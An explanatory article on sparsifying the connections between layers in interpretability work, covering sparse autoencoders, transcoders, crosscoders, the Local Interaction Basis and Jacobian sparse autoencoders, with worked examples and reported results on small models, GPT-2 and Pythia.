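# Sparsifying computation between layers of neural networks for interpretability

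## Why sparse features can still be densely connected

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs, in terms a person can follow step by step. Researchers usually start by breaking the network's internal activity into features. A feature is a direction or unit in the network's activations that stands for one property of the input, such as "this text is in French". Existing methods can find sparse features, meaning that only a few are active on any one input. Explaining the computation also requires knowing how features are connected, meaning which earlier features activate a later one and how strongly. A feature that is active on one word in ten thousand may still depend on hundreds of features in the layer before, and an explanation with hundreds of terms is close to unreadable. Work on sparsifying computation between layers tries to make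 these connections sparse too.

### Transformers and superposition

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel because it does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its result back.

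A layer has two parts. Attention heads move information between tokens, so that a head reads from the residual stream of one token and writes to that of another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a weight matrix to get a longer list of numbers, the neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original size. A common choice of nonlinear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. For a token with vector $x$, one layer computes

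$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x, \text{earlier tokens}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so what it writes stays there until a later layer cancels it. A feature from layer 3 may well still be there at layer 20.

An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the layers so far contain 100 neurons for every dimension they can write to, as Elhage and colleagues point out. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed in small networks that a model can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a readout along one feature's direction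 also picks up part of every overlapping feature that is active at the same time. If features are rarely active, this seldom happens and the model can tolerate it. Superposition is also a standard explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which makes single neurons poor units of explanation.

### Dictionaries: autoencoders, transcoders, crosscoders

The usual tool for pulling overlapping features apart is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It rewrites one layer's activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as

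$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The first equation is the encoder. It turns the activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector $z$, whose entries are the latents. The second is the decoder: each latent has its own column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of those columns, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus a constant. Training makes the following loss small:

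$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term penalises the L1 norm of the latents, the sum of their absolute values. Researchers would prefer to penalise L0, the number of nonzero latents, but L0 changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. They use L1 instead, which also shrinks all active latents toward zero. Gao and colleagues avoid the penalty with the TopK rule, $z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}))$, which keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the reconstruction error alone, and the researcher sets the number of active latents directly. Gao and colleagues used this method to train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations.

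A latent is only a candidate feature. To test whether the model uses it, researchers ablate it by setting it to zero or to its average value, and see what changes downstream. Ablations also help identify circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's units and connections claimed to carry out one behaviour, and its faithfulness is how closely it matches what the original model computes.

A transcoder is a wide, sparsely active replacement for an MLP, trained to produce the MLP's output from the MLP's input. It therefore describes a step of computation, whereas an SAE describes what a vector contains. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use nearly the same equations as for an SAE, with latents $z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$ and output $\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$, but the error term is $\lVert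 \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2$. In a blind comparison on a model with 410 million parameters, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder latents interpretable, against 38 of 50 from an SAE. Transcoder latents thus seem about as interpretable as SAE latents, but a circuit found in a transcoder is a circuit in the replacement, so its faithfulness to the original MLP needs a separate check.

A crosscoder has one set of latents for several layers at once. In Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, the encoder adds up contributions from the activations $a^l$ of every layer $l$, and a separate decoder for each layer reconstructs that layer from the shared latents:

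$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W^l_{\text{enc}}\, a^l + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^l = W^l_{\text{dec}}\, f + b^l_{\text{dec}}.$$

A crosscoder can then represent a property that persists through ten layers with one latent instead of ten, even if the property's direction changes between layers. It is less certain that trained crosscoders do this. The ICML paper *fmxcoders* reports that the decoder weights of a standard crosscoder latent are spread evenly over the layers, but that only one or two layers on average effectively drive its activation.

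### What counts as a connection

There are two common ways to put a number on the connection between two features. One is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives that gives how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Take a function with two inputs and two outputs, $y_1 = 3x_1$ and $y_2 = x_1 x_2$. Its Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} \partial y_1/\partial x_1 & \partial y_1/\partial x_2 \\ \partial y_2/\partial x_1 & \partial y_2/\partial x_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ x_2 & x_1 \end{pmatrix},$$

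and at the point $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 5$ its rows are $(3, 0)$ and $(5, 2)$. The zero means that $y_1$ does not respond to $x_2$. Three entries are nonzero, so L0 is 3, and the absolute values add up to an L1 of 10. The matrix holds for one input only. At $x_1 = 0$ the bottom right entry is zero as well, although $y_2$ depends on $x_2$ nearly everywhere else.

The other measure is the virtual weight, which comes from the weight matrices alone and is the same for every input. Because the residual stream is linear, Elhage and colleagues can multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of any later layer and treat the product as a direct connection between the two. The virtual weight between two transcoder latents is the dot product of the earlier latent's decoder vector and the later latent's encoder vector. Multiplying this weight by the earlier latent's activation on a given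 input gives that latent's direct contribution to the later one.

Dunefsky and colleagues give an example of what measurements on single inputs can miss. Suppose an experiment on one sentence shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature. The result doesn't show whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the later feature stays off in some sentences where the Polish feature fires. A virtual weight describes the direct link between two features independently of the input.

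Sparse activations can still be densely connected. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) puts one SAE on the input of an MLP and another on its output, with 32 latents active per token in each. A single token then has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs of active latents that might be connected, and ordinary SAE training does not reward keeping the number of connections small. The MLP adds to the problem because, as Dunefsky and colleagues note, an SAE direction is typically a mixture of a great many neurons. Changing one input latent therefore changes many neurons, each through its own nonlinearity, and each output latent depends on many neurons. Farnik and colleagues describe the result as sparse latents on both sides of the MLP with a dense computational graph between them, and they add a penalty on the Jacobian during training to make that graph sparser.

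Superposition makes virtual weights dense for a different reason. Let three features share a two-dimensional stream, with directions of length 1 spaced 120 degrees apart, and let three later features each read along one of those directions. The model needs three connections. But the dot product of any two different directions is −0.5, so the matrix of virtual weights is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

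with nine nonzero entries. If only one feature is on, a ReLU wipes out the negative contributions, which is how a model can carry such entries at little cost. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* uses the name interference weights for virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, and argues that even a perfect set of features would have them, because the features still have to pass through too few dimensions. Telling them apart from useful weights in a trained model takes measurements of their effect.

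All this makes it worth keeping three properties separate:

- Activation sparsity: each feature is active only occasionally.
- Circuit sparsity: most features have no connection to most other features.
- Weight sparsity: most entries of the network's weight matrices are exactly zero.

If the features are neurons and individual channels of the residual stream, weight sparsity also produces circuit sparsity, because the weights are the connections between features. Training a network with most of its weights at zero achieves this directly but takes a lot of compute. Activation sparsity doesn't guarantee either weight sparsity or circuit sparsity. Farnik and colleagues call sparsity in the connections "computational sparsity", *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) calls it "interaction sparsity", and other writers call it "circuit sparsity". A plain name for all of these is "connection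 sparsity".

### Shape and colour

There can also be a trade-off between activation sparsity and connection sparsity. Suppose every input is either a square or a circle, and either red or blue. The first layer represents the input with four binary features (square, circle, red and blue), exactly two of which are active. The network does no further computation on these features, so the vector in the next layer is the sum of a shape direction and a colour direction. The four possible directions are orthogonal unit vectors. A researcher now wants a dictionary for that next layer.

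Dictionary A keeps the same four features. Each latent copies one feature of the previous layer, which makes four connections in total. On a red square, the "square" and "red" latents are active. Among the active features, the Jacobian has a 1 for square to square, a 1 for red to red and zeros elsewhere, so the absolute derivatives add up to 2.

Dictionary B has a latent for each combination: red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle. Each computes

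$$2\,\text{ReLU}(\text{shape} + \text{colour} - 1.5),$$

where "shape" and "colour" are the two features that the combination names. On a red square the matching latent gets $2 \times (1 + 1 - 1.5) = 1$. The red-circle latent sees only one of its two features, falls below the threshold and stays at 0, as do the remaining two. The decoder direction for "red square" is the red direction plus the square direction, so one active latent rebuilds the whole vector. Each of the four latents depends on two features, which makes eight connections. The active latent has a derivative of 2 with respect to "red" and another 2 with respect to "square", and the sum is 4.

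| | Dictionary A (separate) | Dictionary B (combinations) |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 4 | 4 |
| Active on each input | 2 | 1 |
| Connections | 4 | 8 |
| Sum of absolute derivatives, active features | 2 | 4 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

A and B reconstruct the activations equally well. Activation sparsity favours B, since a TopK autoencoder with $k = 1$ can reach zero error only with B, and the L1 penalty is also lower for B. But A has sparser connections, and here it is the better description because the network carried shape and colour forward separately and never computed "red square". If the network had added something to its activations for red squares only, a latent for that combination would have been justified despite needing two connections.

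On any single input, both dictionaries have exactly two nonzero derivatives, so the derivative sums are 2 for A and 4 for B only because B's slope is steeper. If the threshold were 1 instead of 1.5, a slope of 1 would be enough and both sums would be 2. Many SAEs fix decoder directions at length 1. B's latent would then have to reach √2 instead of 1, and its sum would be about 2.8 even with the lower threshold. The connection counts, eight against four, don't depend on the threshold or the decoder length.

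More properties widen the gap. With ten shapes and ten colours, A needs 20 latents and 20 connections, while B needs 100 latents and 200 connections. With ten sizes as well, A needs 30 latents and 30 connections, while B needs 1,000 and 3,000. B still has only one active latent, while A now has three. In their survey, Shi and colleagues mention the same incentive to use one latent for a conjunction, which requires fewer active latents than using two for its parts. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case in a footnote. An infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent could reconstruct every activation perfectly by placing latents densely throughout the space, but it would have no interesting structure.

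### Dictionaries that change from layer to layer

Researchers who want a circuit through a whole model have often trained a separate SAE on every layer and then looked for connections between them. This produces many connections even when the dictionaries are perfect. Lindsey and colleagues describe a hypothetical case where two features are present across five layers and combine into a third that is present in the last three. Separate dictionaries would represent these features with 13 latents, and most of the connections would only show a feature causing itself in the next layer. An ideal crosscoder would have three latents, one for each feature. They warn, though, that a causal account that skips the intermediate layers probably differs from what the model does.

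Real dictionaries also don't always represent the same feature in the same way from one layer to the next. Fillingham and colleagues list three ways this happens: a feature with its own latent in one layer may be missing from the next layer's dictionary, split into finer latents there, or absorbed into a related latent. Each mismatch adds connections that come from the SAEs rather than from the model.

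If one dictionary has a latent for "red" but the next does not, the redness in the activations either ends up in the reconstruction error or is split among narrower latents, such as those for red cars and red flags. When it is split, the earlier "red" latent appears to connect to all of these narrower latents.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) contains a simple example of feature splitting. One of the SAEs they examined, from a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, has one latent for tokens that begin with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens that begin with a capital "L". Chanin and colleagues do not regard this as a problem in itself, since both latents are easy to recognise. In a circuit, however, the split is a problem because it adds connections. If the previous layer has a single latent for "starts with L", that latent needs two outgoing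 connections, and both of the later latents need a further input to tell capitals from small letters.

Absorption is harder to spot. In the same paper, a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S" fired on most such tokens but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word fired instead. The specific latent's decoder direction had only about a fifth of the main latent's alignment with the "starts with S" direction, but the latent fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of that direction. Ablating it made the model much worse at naming the first letter of "short". The ablation no longer had a significant effect when the "starts with S" component was removed from the latent first, so the specific latent had absorbed the general feature.

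Chanin and colleagues trace absorption to the sparsity objective, and a toy experiment supports them. They built activations from four known features and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then let feature 1 fire only when feature 0 was also on, just as "short" implies "starts with S". Latent 0 now fired for feature 0 except when feature 1 was present, and latent 1 represented the sum of both features' directions. They also prove that absorption lowers the SAE's loss in this setting, because, as with Dictionary B, one latent is active where representing the two features separately would take two.

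Suppose one layer's dictionary has clean latents for "starts with S" and "short", but in the next layer's dictionary the "short" latent has absorbed the "starts with S" feature. The model passes both features along unchanged, which should take two connections. But the later "starts with S" latent has to stay off for "short", so it gets a negative connection from the earlier "short" latent, and another for each other word whose latent has absorbed the feature. A reader of this circuit would wrongly conclude that the model suppresses the first-letter feature on certain words.

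Chanin and colleagues tested hundreds of language-model SAEs and found absorption in every one. Changing the size or sparsity of the SAE did not eliminate it. Later designs reduce absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, train nested portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on their own, so that specialised latents cannot take over the function of general ones. Shi and colleagues report that on a Gemma 2 model with about two billion parameters, this reduced a measure of first-letter absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 and lowered explained variance by two percentage points. However, the method still fits one layer at a time, and its objective has no term that would make the dictionaries of neighbouring layers consistent with each other.

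## The Local Interaction Basis: rotating activations so that layers interact sparsely

An early attempt to choose features by their connections came from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in May 2024. In *The Local Interaction Basis* (LIB), Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues looked for new coordinates for each layer's activations, so that each coordinate affects few coordinates of the next layer. They computed these coordinates from averages over a dataset using standard linear algebra, without training a dictionary. LIB had some success on small networks but did not work well on language models.

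The method assumes that networks have no more features than dimensions, in directions that don't line up with single neurons. The alternative is that networks use superposition to represent more features than they have dimensions. A basis has at most as many directions as the space has dimensions, whereas an SAE's dictionary is "overcomplete", meaning that it has more. Bushnaq and colleagues knew that SAEs gave the most readable features at the time, but they tested the assumption of no superposition because it is simpler.

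*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024), a companion theory paper, gives the reason to expect sparse connections. Many different settings of a network's weights compute the same function. For example, if neurons $a$ and $b$ are equal on every input, a later neuron that computes $3a + 2b$ could compute $5a$ instead, which removes the connection from $b$. The paper shows that a ReLU network has a representation with at least one missing connection for each freedom of this kind. The same holds for the freedom that arises when several neurons always switch on and off together. LIB is a more practical procedure based on part of this theory. It removes redundancy in the activations and gradients, but does not look for neurons that switch together.

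### Two changes of coordinates

Bushnaq and colleagues first rewrite the network as a chain in which each layer depends only on the one before. In a transformer, this means passing the residual stream through every layer as part of its input and output. They also treat each bias as a weight on an extra activation that always equals 1.

They then apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. With $f$ for a layer's activations and $H$ for the operation that subtracts their average, the calculation is

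$$G = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x} (Hf(x))(Hf(x))^T = U^T D\, U, \qquad \tilde f = (D^{1/2})^{+}\, U H f .$$

The matrix $U$ rotates the activations onto the principal components, and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the variance along each one. The plus sign marks a pseudoinverse, which divides by each nonzero entry and drops directions where the entry is zero. The remaining directions are uncorrelated and have variance 1.

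The other change of coordinates uses the Jacobian to the next layer. The right singular vectors of a matrix are perpendicular input directions that the matrix maps to perpendicular output directions, and each singular value gives the amount of stretching. Bushnaq and colleagues stack the Jacobians from all inputs into one tall matrix and find its right singular vectors:

$$J_{ij}(x) = \frac{\partial \hat f^{\,\text{next}}_i}{\partial \tilde f_j}, \qquad M_{jj'} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_x \sum_i J_{ij}(x)\,J_{ij'}(x) = (V^T \Lambda V)_{jj'} .$$

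The rows of $V$ are the singular vectors, and $\Lambda$ holds the squared singular values, up to the division by the size of the dataset. A direction with a value of zero has no effect on the next layer and drops out, even if the activations vary a lot along it. The others grow or shrink in proportion to their effect. The full change of coordinates for one layer is

$$\hat f = \Lambda^{1/2}\, V\, (D^{1/2})^{+}\, U H f .$$

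Because $J$ uses the next layer's new coordinates, the calculation must run backwards from the output. The final layer gets only the centring and the PCA rotation. At each earlier layer, the method also drops directions that affect only directions already dropped from later layers.

A linear example shows what the rotation is for. Let the activations $x_1$ and $x_2$ already have variance 1 and no correlation, and let the next layer compute $y_1 = 2x_1 + 2x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$. All four connections are nonzero. Then

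$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has eigenvalues 8 and 2. The new coordinates, before scaling, are $u = (x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $v = (x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt2$. In these terms $y_1 = \sqrt8\,u$ and $y_2 = \sqrt2\,v$, so two connections remain. After scaling by $\Lambda^{1/2}$, both have strength 1.

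In the theory paper, Bushnaq and colleagues prove that this always works for linear networks, so every layer's features connect one to one with the next layer's. Nonlinear layers have no such guarantee, because the Jacobian differs from input to input and the method must use one rotation for the whole dataset. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the singular vectors of the stacked matrix as a guess at the best basis, and have not proved that this basis gives the sparsest interactions.

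### Measuring the connections with integrated gradients

The researchers need a number for each connection to draw a graph of them, but a plain derivative can be misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the derivative is 0, although the output depends only on $x$.

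Their alternative, integrated gradients, averages the derivative along the straight line from a baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance between the two. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the change in the output. With several inputs, the attributions add up to the total change in the output, a property called completeness.

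LIB applies this between hidden layers. If $F$ is the function from one layer's features to the next layer's, the influence of feature $j$ on feature $i$ for input $x$, and the strength of the edge between them over the dataset, are

$$A_{ij}(x) = f_j(x)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{z = \alpha f(x)} d\alpha, \qquad E_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_x A_{ij}(x)^2}.$$

Squaring before averaging prevents positive and negative influences from cancelling. With a baseline of zero and no separate biases, moving along the path only scales the input to each ReLU, so no neuron switches on or off and the derivative stays constant. The integral then reduces to the activation times the ordinary derivative. Bushnaq and colleagues use this shortcut for GELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU, where it is only approximate.

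They justify integrated gradients as the only method with a certain list of desirable properties. An accompanying post, *Interpretability: Integrated Gradients is a decent attribution method* (2024), derives this claim from an older theorem in economics and a requirement about changes of coordinates. Relying on that theorem is a weak point, since *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) had already shown that it concerns a different class of functions and so does not apply to neural networks in the way the 2017 paper assumed. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, have since established uniqueness under other sets of axioms.

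The post acknowledges that it has no principled way to choose the baseline, and that averaging over a dataset loses completeness. A commenter on the post doubts that completeness is worth having. Fillingham and colleagues nevertheless use integrated gradients in SCALAR, their later measure of interaction sparsity.

LIB's edge strengths matter mainly as a ranking of connections, and the researchers test this ranking by ablation. To cut the edge from $j$ to $i$, they set feature $j$ to zero when computing feature $i$, but compute the other features in $i$'s layer normally. They remove edges, weakest first, as long as the model keeps a chosen level of performance. Fewer remaining edges indicate a sparser basis. If the ranking is poor, an important edge may be removed before useless ones, making the final count too high. Setting features to zero can also produce activations that did not occur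 in training.

### Results on two small networks

Bushnaq and colleagues first tested LIB against plain PCA on five one-layer transformers trained to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. The models were trained from different random starting points, and all reached 100% accuracy. Earlier research had found that such models represent the numbers as waves of a few frequencies and combine the waves, so clean features should each contain one frequency.

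LIB was better than PCA at leaving out directions that the models don't use. The researchers checked the first 25 features between the attention and MLP layers by hand and counted 14 apparently irrelevant PCA features across the five models, compared with 3 from LIB. LIB's features were not clearly purer, though. They also counted how many of the ten most important features in each layer had a single wave explaining over 90% of their variance. Across four of the models, the totals were 61 for LIB and 63 for PCA. In the fifth, they were 13 for LIB and 5 for PCA.

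The results for connections were also mixed. To keep accuracy above 99.9%, LIB needed fewer edges than PCA across the attention layer in all five models, but across the MLP in only three. An algorithm that groups strongly connected features separated the frequencies well in one model, but Bushnaq and colleagues tuned a setting by hand for that model and say they picked it for its simplicity. They conclude that the grouping was not reliable.

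LIB did best on small image classifiers. These were MLPs with two hidden layers of 60 neurons, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Their accuracy was only about 47%, so they probably relied on crude cues such as colour and brightness. LIB needed fewer edges than PCA at every layer in all five models. In the model shown in most detail, 25 edges between each pair of layers kept accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original, although there are 3,600 possible edges between the hidden layers alone.

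In the same model, LIB found one direction in each layer that separates animals from vehicles, while PCA spread this distinction over several directions. The LIB direction in the final layer separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.932, compared with 0.946 for the model's full output. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen picture from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen picture from the other.

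Whether a picture shows an animal or a vehicle explains only 54% of the variance along that direction. To test whether the rest was noise, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced each activation along the direction with the average for the picture's true group, and accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction to tell animals from vehicles, but weaker evidence that the direction does nothing else. The replacement also gives the model the correct answer to part of its task, and the resulting gain in accuracy could hide the loss of a second function.

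### Results on language models

GPT-2 small, the larger of the two language models, has 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. TinyStories-1M has about a million parameters, 8 layers and a residual stream of 64 dimensions, and was trained on simple children's stories.

On GPT-2 small, the researchers could remove 80 to 95% of the edges in either basis before the loss rose by 0.1, a threshold they call arbitrary and fairly generous. LIB allowed slightly more removals in most MLP layers and some early attention layers, but the results were noisy. With 768 features on each side, removing 80% of the edges leaves each feature with an average of 154 connections, and removing 95% leaves 38, which is still far too many for a readable circuit.

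The features were no easier to interpret than those from PCA. The four most important LIB directions clearly track a token's position in the text, which explains about 97% of their variance. A sample of the other directions made little sense. One responded most strongly to the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames starting with H, but this did not explain the texts that activated it moderately. In the graph, position influences most of the attention layer's output, as expected, but Bushnaq and colleagues could not make much sense of the rest. They found no evidence of separate modules.

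LIB was consistently sparser than PCA in the attention and MLP layers of TinyStories-1M. The researchers suggest that this could be due to the smaller model or to the extra data they used to compute the Jacobians, about 10 million tokens compared with 512,000 for GPT-2 small. They did not rerun GPT-2 small with more data. They argue that even increasing the share of removable edges from about 80% to 90% would not have made a different kind of analysis possible.

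### Too few directions

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that LIB is promising on toy models but does not achieve its aim on language models. They speculate that this is because language models have more features than a basis can represent.

No basis can give each feature its own coordinate when there are more features than dimensions. Take three features 120 degrees apart in a two-dimensional space, as in the earlier example of interference. Any basis has two coordinates, and each coordinate is zero along only one line, so each responds to at least two of the three features. If the features are independent, equally common and equally strong, the activations also vary by the same amount in every direction. If three later neurons each read one feature, $M$ is the same in every direction too, so the axes LIB picks are arbitrary. An SAE with three latents could give each feature its own direction.

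More data would not remove this limit, because $G$ and $M$ have one row per dimension and so can never yield more directions than dimensions. Their entries are also averages over the whole dataset, so a feature active on one token in ten thousand contributes very little to them. The readable directions in GPT-2 small were the ones for position, which is consistent with this because position applies to every token.

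However, the experiments don't establish that superposition was the cause. The smaller sample may have hurt LIB on GPT-2 small, and a single rotation may work poorly for a strongly nonlinear model even without superposition. The TinyStories-1M result also counts slightly against the superposition explanation, because that model has only 64 dimensions for its features, yet LIB gave it sparser connections than PCA. A direct test would change only the number of directions and keep the model, data and edge measure the same.

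Bushnaq and colleagues proposed extending the method to overcomplete dictionaries. Farnik and colleagues' Jacobian SAEs, published the following year, use such dictionaries. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which also draws on research into degeneracy, splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. It looks for weight components that are unnecessary on some inputs, whereas LIB can discard a direction only if it is irrelevant across the whole dataset.

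## Penalising the Jacobian between two sparse autoencoders

Jacobian SAEs combine the overcomplete dictionaries that LIB lacked with a training loss that directly penalises dense connections. Farnik and colleagues jointly train two SAEs, one on an MLP's input and one on its output, and penalise the Jacobian between their latents. LIB averages over the dataset, whereas this penalty applies to each token separately, so it also covers connections that occur on only a few inputs. Training changes the latents that describe the MLP but not the MLP itself.

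### The function between latents and the loss

Call the MLP $f$, with input $x$ and output $y = f(x)$. The input SAE has an encoder $e_x$ and a decoder $d_x$, and the output SAE has $e_y$ and $d_y$. Farnik and colleagues define a function from the input latents $s_x$ to the output latents $s_y$:

$$f_s = e_y \circ f \circ d_x \circ \tau_k .$$

The steps run from right to left. Apply the TopK rule $\tau_k$ to the input latents, decode them into an ordinary activation vector, run the MLP on it, and encode the result. The entry $J_{ij}$ of this function's Jacobian is the derivative of output latent $i$ with respect to input latent $j$. The training loss is

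$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}(x, \hat x) + \text{MSE}(y, \hat y) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2} \sum_{i}\sum_{j} |J_{ij}| ,$$

where MSE is the mean squared error of each reconstruction. TopK makes a penalty on the latents themselves unnecessary. At most $k^2$ entries of the Jacobian can be nonzero, so dividing by $k^2$ turns the sum into an average. With $\lambda = 0$ the loss gives two ordinary TopK SAEs, which serve as the baseline in the experiments. In the earlier example of shapes and colours, the new term favours separate latents for shape and colour over latents for their combinations, provided $k$ is at least 2.

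Farnik and colleagues first trained the output SAE on the MLP's outputs for the reconstruction $\hat x$. Training was unstable because every change to the input SAE also changed the output SAE's training data, and the early reconstructions contained almost no information. They now run the MLP on the original $x$, so both SAEs learn from activations that occur in the unmodified model. The function $f_s$ still applies the MLP to $\hat x$, so it describes the model's MLP only as well as the input SAE reconstructs $x$.

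### Computing the Jacobian

A naive implementation would need far too much memory. With 1,000 tokens in a batch and 32,000 latents in each SAE, the Jacobians have 1,000 × 32,000 × 32,000 entries, or about a trillion. But with $k = 32$, only the 1,024 pairs of active latents matter for each token, which is about one in a million of that token's entries.

The $\tau_k$ at the start of $f_s$ makes this reduction exact. The input SAE has already set all but $k$ latents to zero, so $\tau_k$ changes only the derivatives, not the latents' values. It keeps a latent outside the top $k$ at zero after a small nudge, so the nudge has no effect downstream. Without $\tau_k$, the Jacobian would also have entries for switching on a $(k+1)$th latent, a state that the input SAE can never produce.

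Automatic differentiation would still need $k$ backward passes to fill in the remaining entries. Farnik and colleagues instead derive a formula by hand for the type of MLP in GPT-2, which computes $z = W_1 x + b_1$ and $y = W_2\,\phi(z) + b_2$ with a nonlinear function $\phi$. For the active latents, $f_s$ is a chain of simple steps:

$$s_x \;\xrightarrow{W_x^{\text{dec}}}\; \hat x \;\xrightarrow{W_1}\; z \;\xrightarrow{\phi}\; \phi(z) \;\xrightarrow{W_2}\; y \;\xrightarrow{W_y^{\text{enc}}}\; s_y .$$

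Biases have no effect on derivatives. The derivative of a matrix multiplication is the matrix itself, and $\phi$ acts on each neuron separately, so its derivative is a diagonal matrix with one slope per neuron. By the chain rule, the Jacobian is the product of these pieces:

$$J^{\text{active}} = \underbrace{\big(W_y^{\text{enc, active}}\, W_2\big)}_{k \,\times\, \text{neurons}} \;\; \underbrace{\text{diag}\big(\phi'(z)\big)}_{\text{neurons} \,\times\, \text{neurons}} \;\; \underbrace{\big(W_1 W_x^{\text{dec, active}}\big)}_{\text{neurons} \,\times\, k} .$$

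The product uses only the encoder rows of the active output latents and the decoder columns of the active input latents. Computing it takes three matrix multiplications, because multiplying by a diagonal matrix only rescales rows.

As a small example, take an MLP with three ReLU neurons. One reads "square", one reads "red", and the third computes $\text{ReLU}(\text{square} + \text{red} - 1.5)$. Let one output latent copy the first neuron and another take twice the third. On a red square, with both inputs at 1, all three neurons have slope 1 and

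$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & & \\ & 1 & \\ & & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first output latent depends on "square" alone, and the second depends on both inputs. If "red" falls to 0.25, the third neuron switches off, its slope becomes 0, and every entry in the second row becomes 0. For a given set of active latents, only the diagonal matrix in the middle changes from input to input.

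Each entry in the formula is also a sum over neurons. A neuron contributes the product of three numbers: how strongly the input latent drives it, its current slope, and how strongly the output latent reads from it. An entry can be near zero because no neuron links the two latents, or because many do and their contributions cancel. The penalty doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a sparse Jacobian doesn't imply that each connection runs through only a few neurons.

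Farnik and colleagues timed the method on a small model with 100 million training tokens. Training a Jacobian SAE pair took 72 minutes on average, compared with 33 minutes for a single ordinary SAE. Two ordinary SAEs would take about 66 minutes, so the penalty adds less than a tenth to the training time.

### Results on the Pythia models

The experiments use three models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters from Pythia, a public family of language models. Each SAE has 32 or 64 times as many latents as the activation vector has dimensions, and keeps 32 of them active per token. Training used 300 million tokens of the Pile, a large public text collection.

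An L1 penalty on the Jacobian pushes entries toward zero without making them exactly zero, so counting nonzero entries would not show any improvement. Farnik and colleagues instead count the entries above small thresholds such as 0.01. On layer 15 of the largest model, over 10 million tokens, Jacobian SAEs had far fewer such entries than ordinary SAEs. The same pattern held in the two smaller models.

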